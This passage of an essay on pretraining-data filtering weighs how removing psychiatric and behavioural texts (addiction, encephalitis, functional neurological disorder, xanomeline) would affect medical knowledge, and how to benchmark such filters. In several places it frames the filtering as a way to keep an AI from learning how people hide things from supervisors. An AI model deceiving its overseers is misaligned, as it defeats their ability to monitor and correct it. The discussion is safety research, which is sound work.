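Several of the eleven criteria have no animal version. Rats develop tolerance and withdrawal, and an experimenter can measure how much time they spend seeking a drug. But a rat cannot take more than it intended, break a promise to stop, or neglect a job. Rats give up cocaine when offered saccharin. A person may quit for reasons a rat doesn't have, such as a daughter who has stopped bringing her friends home. A model trained only on the animal work might suggest a compound that reduces lever pressing, but it would need trials in people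 to determine whether those who took the compound stayed off drugs.

Nor does removing people from the experiments remove everything that helps to predict them. Heyman explains addiction partly by hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of choice that researchers have found in several species, including humans. In its usual form, the present value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how impatient the chooser is. Suppose a man values an evening's drinking at 50 and a clear head the next morning at 100, and that k is 0.2 per hour. At nine in the morning, the drinking is 12 hours away and worth 14.7 to him, while the clear head is 24 hours away and worth 17.2, so he resolves to stay sober. At nine in the evening, the drinking is worth the full 50 and the clear head only 29.4, so he drinks.

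The equation predicts that a person will break a resolution, and roughly when. This is a very crude human model, and a system could learn it from papers about animals. Skladany's datarails would exclude it as behavioural economics. A developer mainly worried about detailed models of particular people could reasonably leave it in the training data.

### Every claim with an addiction code

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supplies researchers with files of insurance claims, which they use to study how common diseases are, what treatment costs and which hospitals perform well. CMS started removing addiction-related claims to comply with a 1987 federal regulation that restricts what insurers may disclose about patients in federally funded addiction treatment.

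The law professor Nicholas Bagley and the health economist Austin Frakt criticised the decision in *In NEJM*, a post about their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They say CMS gave no notice. The health policy blog where the post appeared, The Incidental Economist, collected what researchers could find out for themselves. The blog's *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?* reports that none of the senior investigators its author spoke to knew anything was missing when their data arrived.

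A claim is a bill for one hospital stay or visit, and it can list a main diagnosis, several secondary diagnoses and the procedures carried out. A spreadsheet that The Incidental Economist obtained from a government contractor describes two ways of choosing which claims to delete. The narrower option removed a claim if it had a code for addiction treatment or if addiction was the main diagnosis. The broader option, which CMS generally used, removed a claim if addiction appeared anywhere among the diagnoses.

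For example, a hospital might admit a woman with internal bleeding caused by cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Her claim also lists hepatitis C, depression and, in fifth place, alcohol use disorder. CMS would keep the claim under the narrower option but delete all of it under the broader one, including the other four diagnoses, the procedures and the cost of the stay. In most of the claims that CMS deleted, addiction was only a secondary diagnosis.

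The losses look modest as a share of all claims. An analyst who ran the codes on complete Medicare files from 2011 found that they would remove about 5 percent of inpatient claims, 1 percent of claims from outpatient institutions and 0.5 percent of claims from doctors outside hospital. Bagley and Frakt later put the share of Medicare inpatient claims at 6.43 percent in 2013 and 6.8 percent in 2014. Their figure for Medicaid was about 8 percent.

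### Hepatitis C, cirrhosis and depression

In a 2016 study in *JAMA*, Kathryn Rough, an epidemiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and her colleagues measured how the deletions affected the records of other diseases. CMS started deleting claims in late 2013, but the Medicaid files it released were missing claims from as far back as 2007. The files for 2000 to 2006 were complete, so the researchers could look for a sudden drop between 2006 and 2007.

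The researchers chose six conditions that often accompany addiction and, as a check, four that don't. MDedge's *Privacy measure inadvertently suppresses substance abuse data* gives the total as 63 million inpatient and 13.6 billion outpatient claims. The table shows the immediate fall in recorded inpatient diagnoses.

| Condition | Fall in recorded diagnoses | Fall per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
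| Hepatitis C | 57% | 1,233 |
| Tobacco use | 51% | 5,015 |
| Cirrhosis | 49% | 675 |
| Depression | 38% | 2,712 |
| Anxiety | 27% | 795 |
| HIV | 24% | 498 |

Diagnoses of type 2 diabetes, stroke, high blood pressure and kidney disease barely changed. Bagley explains in *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression* that this makes another cause of the drop unlikely. If Medicaid had enrolled healthier people in 2007, or hospitals had started recording fewer diagnoses, diabetes and stroke should have become rarer in the data too.

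The figure for HIV may be low. The raw numbers that Bagley quotes fell from 2,076 to 1,254 per 100,000, or about 40 percent. Rough and her colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate a sudden drop from an existing trend, and attributed 24 percentage points to the sudden drop.

Deleting 8 percent of Medicaid's hospital claims removed about seven times that share of hepatitis C diagnoses, because many people catch the virus by sharing needles. A researcher using the remaining records would therefore have underestimated the share of hepatitis C patients who inject drugs, compared with those who caught the virus in some other way, such as from an old blood transfusion. Bagley and Frakt pointed out that expensive new drugs for hepatitis C were arriving at that time.

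The deletions affected outpatient records much less. Of the six related conditions, only anxiety showed a statistically significant fall, of 6.3 percent. One likely reason is that a doctor's visit produces a short claim with one or two diagnoses, while a hospital stay produces a long one, so deleting an entire outpatient claim removes less information.

Missing claims can also reverse comparisons. Rough and her colleagues give the example of a hospital that often admits people with addictions and so seems to have few readmissions. Suppose it discharges 1,000 patients and 200 are soon readmitted, a rate of 20 percent. If 250 of the 1,000 have an addiction code, and 100 of those 250 are readmitted, deleting their claims leaves 750 patients and 100 readmissions. The rate falls to 13 percent, and the hospital appears better than a rival with a true rate of 15 percent.

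The deletions ended after SAMHSA, the agency responsible for the privacy regulation, changed it in January 2017. The Incidental Economist welcomed the change in *Technical points about the rule that ends the substance use disorder data* (2017), about three years after the first claims went missing.

### Deleting the claim or only the code

CMS was in effect using a document filter, with each claim as a document. Judged by CMS's own list of codes, every claim the filter removed was a correct match, so its precision was 100 percent. The analyst who checked the 2012 Medicare files found almost no claims with those codes left, so its recall was nearly as high. But the filter also removed more than half of the hepatitis C diagnoses from Medicaid's hospital records. This loss came from the decision to delete the whole claim whenever a listed code appeared anywhere on it, so better classification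 could not have prevented it.

A token filter would have deleted only the code for alcohol use disorder from the woman's claim, leaving her cirrhosis, hepatitis C, depression and treatment costs on record. Similarly, in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text, removing tokens harmed models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

However, CMS had a reason to avoid that method, because it wanted to protect privacy and the rest of a claim can reveal what a deleted code was. If a patient takes methadone, a common treatment for opioid addiction, and has a claim for an infected injection site, a reader would have little doubt that the patient injected opioids. Such clues matter much less to a developer who wants to limit an AI's model of humans, because guessing that an anonymous patient used heroin reveals little about what she believes or how to persuade her.

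Developers filtering a corpus of papers have much the same broader and narrower options. They could remove every article that mentions addiction, or only those with addiction as their main subject. The broader option would probably remove much of the literature on hepatitis C, because a full article on its treatment will usually mention people who inject drugs, if only to explain whether the trial admitted them. The narrower option would keep most of that literature, including some passages about drug users' lives. The broader option would remove a smaller share of abstracts than of full articles, just as the deletion of records removed a smaller share of outpatient claims than of hospital claims.

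It is harder to say how much an AI would lose, because Rough and her colleagues counted diagnoses in insurance records and did not train a model on them. A model that lost half of its examples of hepatitis C might still learn nearly as much about the virus, because papers and textbooks repeat the main facts many times. It would lose more if only the deleted records showed some connection, such as how people with both cirrhosis and an opioid addiction respond to a new drug. The figures also come from Medicaid patients in hospital, among whom addiction is common, and addiction might overlap less with other conditions in a corpus of journal articles.

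A fairly cheap experiment could narrow this down. CMS later made the missing claims available, so researchers could train one model on the incomplete files and another on the complete files for the same years, then test how well each predicts liver failure or readmission in patients with hepatitis C. A larger gap between the models for those patients than for patients with diabetes would show that the deletions had damaged the model as well as the statistics.

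### Addiction under the four rules

The rule by subject removes addiction, which both the DSM and MeSH class as a mental disorder. It also removes the lever-pressing experiments on rats, because they are behavioural neuroscience, even though a system would learn almost nothing from them about deceiving its supervisors. The loss to medicine would be large. Heilig and colleagues rank the benefits of treating opioid addiction among the greatest in medicine, and in 2021 they noted that there were still no approved medicines for addiction to stimulants or cannabis, a gap that a biomedical AI might help to fill. The rule is meant to keep papers on hepatitis C and cirrhosis, but whether it does depends on how the developer treats papers that cover both a liver disease and an addiction.

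Under the rule by cause, whether addiction is included depends on whose account the developer accepts. Volkow and colleagues' account might be enough to include it as a disease with a bodily cause, while Heyman's would exclude it. A strict reading probably excludes it, since most people who try a drug never become addicted and there is no accepted biomarker. (A urine test detects drug use, not addiction.) On that reading, the rule would keep a paper on a man's cirrhosis, because alcohol demonstrably scars the liver, and a paper on his delirium during withdrawal, but it would remove a paper on why he kept drinking.

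With no removal, a system learns all of this, including how counsellors talk people into giving up drugs.

The rule that filters by kind of text keeps the eleven criteria, the survey answers, the animal experiments and the trials of methadone. It removes counselling manuals, such as those for motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor gets the patient to make the case for change. It also removes the life stories of people with addictions. An account of a nurse who stole fentanyl from her ward for two years might describe how she chose her shifts, what she told her colleagues and which of them she avoided. A system could learn more from such an account than from most medical texts about how people hide things from the people supervising them.

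This rule would also remove some knowledge of recovery, because Heyman's evidence about why people quit comes partly from interviews with former users. It would keep the percentages but remove the interviews behind them. It would also keep every insurance claim that CMS deleted, because claims contain no stories or instructions.

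## Autoimmune encephalitis and functional neurological disorder as tests of a filter

A filter meant to remove psychiatry is more likely to go wrong on conditions that doctors themselves have trouble classifying than on kidney stones. Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, has a known antibody but often begins with delusions and agitation. Functional neurological disorder (FND) causes weakness or seizures without the brain or nerve damage that usually explains them. A developer could test a filter on texts about these two conditions and six others that are hard to classify, to find out where it fails before running it on millions of documents.

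### Twelve women with tumours

NMDA receptors are proteins on nerve cells that respond to glutamate, a chemical messenger, and help the brain form memories. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the immune system makes antibodies that attach to these receptors, and the nerve cells lose many of their receptors.

A group led by the neurologist Josep Dalmau described four young women with the illness in 2005, when nobody knew which protein the antibodies attacked. *Paraneoplastic Anti–N-methyl-D-aspartate Receptor Encephalitis Associated with Ovarian Teratoma* (Dalmau, Tüzün and colleagues, 2007) identified it as the NMDA receptor in a study of 12 women aged 14 to 44. All 12 had a teratoma, a tumour that can contain many kinds of tissue, and 11 of the tumours were in an ovary. Nine women first developed psychiatric symptoms, such as paranoia, agitation or a change of personality, and the other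 three first lost their short-term memory. Most later had seizures, and ten needed a ventilator.

To find what the antibodies targeted, the researchers applied the women's blood serum or spinal fluid to slices of rat brain. The antibodies stuck mainly to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and also to the surface of living nerve cells in a dish. The researchers then gave human kidney cells the genes for particular parts of the NMDA receptor. The antibodies stuck only to cells that made both NR1 and NR2, which together form a working receptor. All five tumours available for study contained nerve tissue with NR2, so the immune system may have attacked the tumour first and then the brain.

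Eight of the nine women who had their tumours removed got better. One of them, a 17-year-old with two psychiatric admissions, went back to high school and got good grades. Two of the three women who had no surgery died.

A year later, *Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis* (Dalmau, Gleichman and colleagues, 2008) reported on 100 patients, 77 of whom had seen a psychiatrist before any other specialist. The antibodies mainly targeted the receptor's NR1 subunit. Patients' antibodies reduced the number of receptors on nerve cells in a dish, and the number recovered after researchers removed the antibodies. This matches the patients' outcomes, as 75 of them recovered fully or had only mild problems afterwards.

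The share who start with a psychiatrist may have fallen since then. In *The distinctive psychopathology of NMDAR-antibody encephalitis compared with primary psychoses*, Al-Diwani, Theorell and colleagues (2026) found that 36 of 96 patients had first gone to a psychiatric ward. *The Psychiatric Phenotype of Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis* puts that share at up to 60 percent. *Autoimmune encephalitis in the 2000s* suggests that fewer British patients now start in psychiatry, partly because doctors know about the disease. The figures are not directly comparable, because some patients see a psychiatrist without being admitted to a ward. Al-Diwani's patients also came from specialised neurology services, so the sample leaves out people whose psychiatrists missed the disease altogether.

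### Choosing whom to test

Testing everyone with a first episode of psychosis for the antibody would not solve this well because the disease is too rare. Al-Diwani and colleagues estimate that ordinary first episodes are about 1,500 times as common as the encephalitis, and note that commercial blood tests miss up to 20 percent of cases. False positives are a bigger problem. In their review *Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis*, Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues (2025) combine 18 studies in which about 1 percent of the comparison group also had the antibody.

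Suppose doctors test 150,000 people with ordinary psychosis and 100 with the encephalitis. The test finds 80 of the 100 but also flags 1,500 of the others, so only 5 percent of positive results are correct. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues give a higher incidence for the encephalitis, which would make ordinary psychosis only about 300 times as common. Even then, about one in five positive results would be correct.

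Testing spinal fluid is far more reliable, but it requires a needle in the lower back, which many psychiatric hospitals cannot easily arrange. Doctors therefore have to decide whom to test, largely from the patient's mental state. Al-Diwani and colleagues looked at why the 36 patients on psychiatric wards were eventually transferred to general hospitals. Of the 84 reasons in the records, 12 were test results and 72 concerned the clinical picture, such as strange behaviour, seizures or a relative's conviction that something else was wrong.

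The most useful clue is how quickly psychiatric symptoms appear. The median was one day in the encephalitis and 180 days in ordinary first episodes. Even among psychotic patients chosen for a fast and severe onset, it was 21 days. Another clue is catatonia, a state in which a person may stop speaking, stop moving or hold an odd posture for a long time. Paranoid delusions suggest ordinary psychosis, where they were much more common. The symptoms of encephalitis also tend to start with anxiety and low mood in the first days, followed by hallucinations soon after and catatonia within a few weeks.

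Al-Diwani and colleagues turned these clues into a score. A very rapid onset adds two points, and being female or having certain catatonic or delirium-like signs also adds points. Elated mood, racing ideas and delusions, especially paranoid ones, subtract points. The score identified 98 percent of the encephalitis cases and correctly ruled out encephalitis in 93 percent of the others when tested on episodes that the researchers had not used to build it.

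A model trained only on text about the antibody could explain how it removes receptors from a nerve cell, but could not identify which agitated patients should have a spinal tap. It would also need descriptions of encephalitis and ordinary psychosis, because half the score is based on differences between them. The formal criteria also combine psychiatric and neurological symptoms. According to *Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis Associated with Ovarian Teratoma*, a probable diagnosis usually requires symptoms from at least four of six groups within three months. One group is psychiatric or cognitive, and the others include seizures and disturbed speech.

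Nearly all of this knowledge consists of signs, dates and counts, which the rule that filters by kind of text would keep. But that rule would remove the accounts by patients and relatives that gave Al-Diwani and colleagues the idea for their study.

The rule by cause keeps everything about the encephalitis, but it has trouble with papers written before there was a test for it. A case report from 1995 might describe a young woman who became psychotic overnight and catatonic within a fortnight. She may well have had the encephalitis, but the rule would remove her story as psychiatry. Dalmau and colleagues could diagnose seven patients after their deaths because hospitals had stored their spinal fluid, but a developer has only the text. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues also cite a study of recovering patients in which assessors who did not know about the encephalitis found that 14 percent met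 the criteria for schizophrenia for a time. As with delirium, the rule would keep these patients' stories but remove nearly identical ones about people with schizophrenia.

### Hoover's sign

FND presents the reverse difficulty, because its symptoms look neurological but the usual neurological tests find no cause. A woman with FND may be unable to lift her leg off the examination couch, yet put her weight on it when she walks. Doctors once called the illness hysteria, and later conversion disorder.

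For a long time, doctors diagnosed functional neurological disorder (FND) mainly by ruling out other conditions. Many now look for positive signs, meaning findings that occur in FND but not in diseases that damage the nervous system. *Positive Clinical Signs in Functional Neurological Disorders* lists 54 of them. The best known is Hoover's sign, which the American doctor Charles Hoover described in 1908.

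Suppose the woman's right leg is weak. The doctor puts a hand under her right heel and asks her to press down, but feels hardly any force. The doctor then pushes down on her left leg and asks her to raise it. People who raise one leg against resistance automatically press down with the other. If her right heel now presses firmly into the doctor's hand, the nerves and muscles of that leg work, and her difficulty is with moving it deliberately.

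*Neurological Dysfunction in Long COVID Should Not Be Labelled as Functional Neurological Disorder* gives Hoover's sign a sensitivity of 63 percent and a specificity of 100 percent. The specificity is probably an overestimate. As Kanbayashi, Nigam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantitative Measurement of Hoover's Sign*, doctors often use the sign to make the diagnosis, so a study that tests the sign against that diagnosis is partly circular.

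Kanbayashi and colleagues built a floor sensor to measure the sign and tested it on 42 healthy volunteers. They measured how hard a heel pressed down automatically and divided that by how hard it pressed down on request. The ratio averaged about 0.6 in normal legs. It rose to 1.26 when the volunteers pretended to be slightly weak and to 1.83 when they pretended to be too weak to walk. A cutoff of 0.95 detected 91 percent of the attempts to fake severe weakness and misclassified 6 percent of the normal attempts.

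The researchers have not yet reported results from patients. The experiment also shows that the sign is limited, because people who are pretending have it too. Patients with FND are not pretending, but a doctor cannot use a force sensor to tell them apart from people who are.

### Why the criteria no longer require stress

The name "conversion disorder" comes from Freud's idea that the mind converts distress into a bodily symptom. Under the DSM's fourth edition, doctors had to judge that a conflict or other psychological factor was connected with the symptom. The fifth edition dropped this requirement, and doctors now only note whether the illness came with a psychological stressor. *Improving care for patients with functional neurological symptom disorder (FND)* lists the current criteria: a problem with voluntary movement or sensation, findings incompatible with recognised diseases, no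 better explanation, and distress or difficulty in daily life.

One reason for the change is that many patients have no such event to report. *Exploring the Dynamic Relationship Between Migraine and Functional Neurological Disorders* describes the trigger of FND as "identifiable or not". Even when stress is present, it is poor evidence of FND, because people with diseases such as multiple sclerosis also lose their jobs and quarrel with their families. *Weak gluteus maximus and weak iliopsoas with normal gluteus maximus*, which proposes two more positive signs, notes that specialists had long argued for basing the diagnosis on neurological findings.

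Practice seems to have followed. In *Functional neurological disorders among hospitalized patients in a resource-limited setting*, a study from Colombia, doctors cited a recent stressful event as a reason for the diagnosis in 12 percent of patients and described signs of inconsistency in 55 percent. More than 12 percent may have been under stress, because doctors who no longer need to find a stressor may not ask about one.

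Clinicians quoted in the paper on long Covid complain that colleagues now diagnose FND too readily, without a proper search for other causes, and that the diagnosis later turns out to be wrong. *Beyond the Psychiatric Lens* describes a woman with numbness, headaches and abnormal movements who went to emergency departments several times. Doctors thought her symptoms were psychiatric or functional, but she had anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis. To help those doctors, a system would have needed training data on psychosis, FND and this encephalitis.

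Because the criteria changed, a filter will encounter different content in older and newer papers on the same disease. An article on conversion disorder from the 1980s may discuss a patient's marriage at length, while a recent one may report the force of her heel press in newtons. A developer who removed the whole subject as psychiatry would lose both kinds of paper.

### The feeling of being in control

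Research on the mechanism of FND is harder to classify than research on its signs, because it concerns what happens in the brain when people intend to do something. *Imaging biomarkers in functional neurological disorders* (Lozzi, Concetti and Aybek Rusca, 2026) reviews brain-imaging studies of FND. Several studies involve the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing one's own movements. The brain seems to produce this feeling partly by comparing the planned movement with the sensations that follow. If they match, the movement feels deliberate.

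In one experiment, people wore a glove that let the experimenters alter the hand movements the wearers saw, so that these did not always match the movements they intended. Activity in an area towards the back of the right side of the brain changed with the size of the mismatch in healthy people, but not in patients with FND. The patients may therefore have trouble registering whether a movement is their own, which would help explain why a tremor that uses normal nerves and muscles feels involuntary.

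Other studies found that patients had reduced activity in a left frontal region involved in deliberate control, while people faking symptoms did not. The amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things, normally reacts less and less to a series of faces, but in patients it kept reacting. It also had a stronger influence on a region that prepares movements. Lozzi and colleagues suggest that strong feelings of any kind might disturb movement by this route.

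None of these findings can serve as a diagnostic test, and Lozzi and colleagues say that no definitive imaging biomarker exists. It is also unclear which differences cause the symptoms. When researchers used magnetic pulses to restore activity in the area from the glove experiment, the patients did not immediately improve. Perhaps one session was too short, or the area is only one part of a larger network.

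A developer could reasonably classify the glove experiment as a text on mechanisms and keep it, even though it is about intention. It explains how a brain might tell its own movements from other people's, which is of little use for working out what a particular supervisor believes. A filter that searched for words such as "intention", "belief" and "control" might still remove it.

### Eight diseases and three kinds of passage

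A developer could test a filter on such material by collecting 240 passages, ten of each of three kinds for each of eight diseases. The table shows what they might contain. The patients' experiences are invented.

| Disease | Mechanism | Criteria | Patient's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis | Antibodies remove receptors from nerve cells | An antibody in spinal fluid and a typical symptom | A student was sure that her ward was a film set |
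| FND | Weaker activity in a region that prepares movements | Hoover's sign | A woman tells her leg to move and watches it lie there |
| Tourette syndrome | Faulty circuits through the basal ganglia | Several movement tics and at least one vocal tic, for over a year | A boy holds in a shout all through assembly |
| Huntington's disease | A repeated stretch of DNA that is too long | Typical movements and a positive gene test | A man puts off telling his daughters his test result |
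| Epilepsy with functional seizures | Abnormal electrical discharges in some attacks but not others | Video and EEG recordings of both kinds of attack | A woman explains how she tells her attacks apart |
| Autism | Gene variants that affect connections between nerve cells | Differences in social communication, and repetitive behaviour, from early life | A man rehearses a phone call for an hour |
| Catatonia | Possibly too little activity of GABA, a calming messenger | Three of 12 signs, such as mutism | A patient recalls why answering seemed dangerous |
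| Chronic pain | Nerve cells in the spinal cord that become too responsive | Pain that lasts or returns for over three months | A builder hides his bad back from the foreman |

Each condition is hard to classify for a different reason. MeSH lists Tourette syndrome as both neurological and psychiatric. Huntington's disease has a clear cause, but it changes people's moods and tempers. Someone with epilepsy can also have functional seizures, so one patient's notes may cover both. Doctors can find a genetic cause for autism in some people but not in others. Catatonia can result from schizophrenia, depression or encephalitis. Chronic pain may follow an injury or have no visible cause, but in either case the doctor has to ask the patient how much it hurts.

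The developer should choose passages of similar length and date, with some patients' stories in dry medical prose and some mechanisms explained in plain language. If the texts on experience were all long and chatty and those on mechanisms all short and technical, a filter could classify them all correctly by measuring sentence length.

The developer could also include altered copies, replacing "encephalitis" with "schizophrenia" in a passage about a patient's false beliefs and changing nothing else. A filter that follows the rule by kind of text should make the same decision about both versions. If it doesn't, its decision depends on the name of the disease. The papers on delirium and encephalopathy suggest that this could be a common failure.

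Finally, the developer must keep these passages out of the filter's training data. Otherwise the test would be circular in the same way as the studies of Hoover's sign.

### Asking specialists for the right answers

Whether a passage should be removed depends on the filtering rule. The rule based on kind of text removes every passage on experience and keeps the rest. The other two rules divide the passages less clearly.

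| Disease | Rule by subject | Rule by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis | Keep | Keep |
| FND | Disputed | Remove |
| Tourette syndrome | Disputed | Probably remove |
| Huntington's disease | Keep | Keep |
| Epilepsy with functional seizures | Keep the epilepsy; the rest is disputed | Keep the epilepsy only |
| Autism | Remove | Remove, except cases with a known genetic cause |
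| Catatonia | Remove | Depends on the underlying illness |
| Chronic pain | Keep, except the psychology of pain | Depends on whether doctors have found a cause |

Specialists could answer four narrow questions about each passage. Does it belong to psychiatry, psychology or behavioural neuroscience? Does the illness it describes have a known bodily cause or an accepted biomarker? Does it describe what a particular person believed, felt or did? Does it teach a way of changing what someone thinks or does? Asking them only whether a filter should remove the passage would be a mistake, because they would answer according to their own idea of the rule. With answers to the four questions, the developer could work out which passages each rule would remove, without having them relabelled for every rule.

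At least three neurologists and three psychiatrists should label every passage separately, without seeing which journal it came from. If the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups disagree, the definition of the subject is the problem, and more careful labelling will not help.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

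κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Even psychiatrists don't always agree with each other about clinical text. For *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) had two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. The two first decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and agreed on 90.4 percent. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.593. Both said yes to most of the notes, so they would have agreed on about 76 percent by chance, which makes kappa (0.904 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764).

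Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to such lopsided answers. It was 0.874 for the same decisions. A developer could make the labels look mediocre or excellent by reporting only one of these numbers, so it would be better to publish both, along with the raw counts.

When both psychiatrists thought a note was sufficient, they chose the same diagnostic code 79.9 percent of the time and a code from the same broad group, such as mood disorders, 89.5 percent of the time. They agreed well on depression but less well on sudden, short-lived psychosis, a diagnosis that someone with early encephalitis might easily get.

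Both annotators were psychiatrists, and all the patients were in a psychiatric hospital. A neurologist and a psychiatrist could well agree less on the eight borderline diseases. Narrow questions may improve agreement. In another part of the project, three people labelled 149 answers from AI models by, for example, whether the answer asked for more information, and their agreement was between 0.84 and 0.89 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Labelling those answers was much easier than diagnosis, but deciding whether a passage tells what a particular person did is also much easier than diagnosis.

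### A filter that passes the ordinary test

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer who wants to follow the rule by kind of text tests a filter on 1,000 ordinary documents. The set contains 200 psychiatric case reports, which the filter should remove, and 800 papers on subjects such as heart surgery and kidney stones, which it should keep. The filter removes 190 of the case reports and 10 of the other papers. Its precision and recall are both 95 percent, and it classifies 98 percent of the documents correctly.

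The developer then tries the same filter on the 240 borderline passages. Each cell of the table gives the number of passages, out of 40, that the filter removed.

| Diseases | Mechanism | Criteria | Patient's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalitis, FND, autism, catatonia | 12 | 34 | 36 |
| Tourette, Huntington's, epilepsy, chronic pain | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The filter should have removed only the 80 passages on experience. It removed 44 of them and 52 others, so its precision is 46 percent (44 of 96) and its recall is 55 percent (44 of 80). It classified 152 of the 240 passages correctly (63 percent), fewer than the 160 it would have classified correctly by removing nothing.

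The table also shows that the filter had learned to recognise psychiatric vocabulary instead of stories about patients. The criteria for the diseases in the top row are full of words such as "delusion" and "mutism", and the filter removed most of these criteria. It kept most of the stories about the diseases in the bottom row, including the one about the builder who deceives his foreman. The ordinary test did not reveal the problem because every document in it with psychiatric vocabulary was also a story about a patient.

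The developer can measure agreement between the filter and the specialists in the same way as agreement among the specialists. Kappa between the filter and the correct answers is 0.21. If kappa between two specialists is typically 0.8, the filter is clearly much worse than a specialist. If it is only 0.3, the developer should rewrite the questions before concluding that the filter is at fault.

Combining the two tests would hide the problem. If borderline texts made up 2 percent of a corpus, the filter would still classify 97 percent of all the texts correctly. The classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* scored an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, and few web pages are about catatonia.

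Doctors face a real version of this problem when deciding which psychotic patients might have an autoimmune disease. Al-Diwani and colleagues tested an existing checklist for this decision. Among ordinary patients from a community service, it correctly ruled out 99 percent of those without the encephalitis. This fell to 91 percent when the researchers added patients with severe, sudden psychosis and women who had become psychotic after giving birth. If 1 percent of patients had the encephalitis, half of positive results would be correct at the 99 percent rate, but only a tenth at the 91 percent rate.

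A set of 240 passages is big enough to reveal failures as large as those in the invented example, but too small to rank two good filters, because it has only ten passages of each kind for each disease. If a filter correctly handles nine of the ten on patients' experience of catatonia, its true success rate on such texts could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. It would help to collect more passages and have specialists check the filter's mistakes. Software may not be able to replace specialists yet. Al-Diwani and colleagues had doctors read the psychiatric notes for their study because they didn't think language software could reliably extract such details.

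### Sorting texts and modelling people

If a better filter classifies all 240 passages correctly, the developer knows that it follows the rule on difficult texts. This does not prove that a model trained on the remaining corpus lacks a human model.

Some papers on autism, like those on frontotemporal dementia, describe stories used to test theory of mind. The specialists could reasonably judge that such a paper describes a mechanism and no real patient. A perfect filter would then keep the paper and still score 100 percent.

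The model could also learn about people from texts nobody considered borderline. A surgical trial report may record that some patients dropped out because they feared a second operation, or that others falsely said they had done their exercises. The model would learn very little from one such sentence, but a large corpus contains many of them.

A bad score also doesn't mean that the model will understand people well. The filter in the invented example kept 36 stories that it should have removed, but a model might learn almost nothing from borderline texts like these if they are only a small part of the corpus. To find out, the developer would have to train one model on this filter's output and another on a better filter's, then compare how well the two predict characters in stories.

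## Xanomeline and montelukast: what drug research would lose without psychiatry

Removing psychiatry from a corpus would make a system worse at medicine, as the history of two drugs illustrates. Xanomeline began as a treatment for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease and became a treatment for schizophrenia because investigators noticed that patients who took it had fewer hallucinations and delusions. Psychiatric evidence showed that it works. Montelukast is an asthma pill whose US label warns of depression, nightmares and suicidal thoughts, so doctors need psychiatric evidence to judge whether it is safe.

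### An Alzheimer's drug with an unexpected effect

Nerve cells use the chemical messenger acetylcholine to signal to one another and to organs such as the gut. Muscarinic receptors are one family of proteins that respond to it. *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia* (Mansour, Hajjar and colleagues, 2026) describes five types, M1 to M5. Activating M1, M3 or M5 generally makes a nerve cell more excitable, while activating M2 or M4 makes it less so.

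Alzheimer's disease damages the cells that release acetylcholine, so in the 1990s several companies looked for a substitute. Chemists at Eli Lilly modelled xanomeline on arecoline, the stimulant in betel nuts, as *From betel nuts to Cobenfy* recounts. Xanomeline acts on all five types of muscarinic receptor, but most strongly on M1 and M4.

*Effects of xanomeline, a selective muscarinic receptor agonist, on cognitive function* (Bodick et al., 1997) describes a six-month trial in which 343 people with Alzheimer's took one of three doses of xanomeline or a placebo. Patients on the highest dose did better than the placebo group on the ADAS-Cog, the usual test of memory and thinking. But 52 percent of the high-dose group stopped taking the drug because of side effects, mostly in the gut, and about one in eight fainted.

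The investigators had also rated behavioural symptoms on a scale. Hallucinations, delusions, suspiciousness, agitation and vocal outbursts became less common, and higher doses reduced them more. Nobody had anticipated this, because the accepted theory attributed hallucinations to too much dopamine, and xanomeline does not act on dopamine directly. According to Mansour and colleagues, every antipsychotic approved before late 2024 worked mainly through the dopamine D2 receptor.

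A system given only the memory scores and side effects would reasonably have classed xanomeline as a failure, and a filter could easily remove the rest of the evidence. PubMed's headings for the trial include "Alzheimer Disease", "Cognition Disorders" and "Mental Disorders", each with the psychology subheading. "Mental Disorders" belongs only to the psychiatric branch of MeSH, so a developer who deleted every paper with a heading in that branch would lose the trial. The gentler filter would keep it only if the Alzheimer's heading were enough to protect the whole paper.

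### Animals on amphetamine and ketamine

Behavioural neuroscientists test possible antipsychotics on animals given a drug such as amphetamine, phencyclidine (PCP) or ketamine. These drugs can cause psychosis in people, and in rodents they cause restless or repetitive behaviour. If a new compound reduces that behaviour, it may also reduce psychosis. *A New Era of Muscarinic Acetylcholine Receptor Modulators in Neurological Diseases* describes xanomeline as having a strong effect in these tests.

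The animal work suggested that the effect in the 1997 trial was not specific to dementia, and it helped explain how a drug that does not bind to dopamine receptors could affect dopamine. Xanomeline slowed the firing of dopamine cells in one part of the midbrain but not in the substantia nigra, a nearby region important for movement. This may be why the drug does not cause the stiffness and tremor common with older antipsychotics. Mansour and colleagues describe the M4 receptor as a brake on dopamine, partly because activating it reduces the release of acetylcholine, which would otherwise stimulate dopamine cells.

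Rats cannot report hearing voices, so experimenters measure their movement and infer the rest. They choose the tests partly because existing antipsychotics pass them, so the tests might miss a drug that works in a different way.

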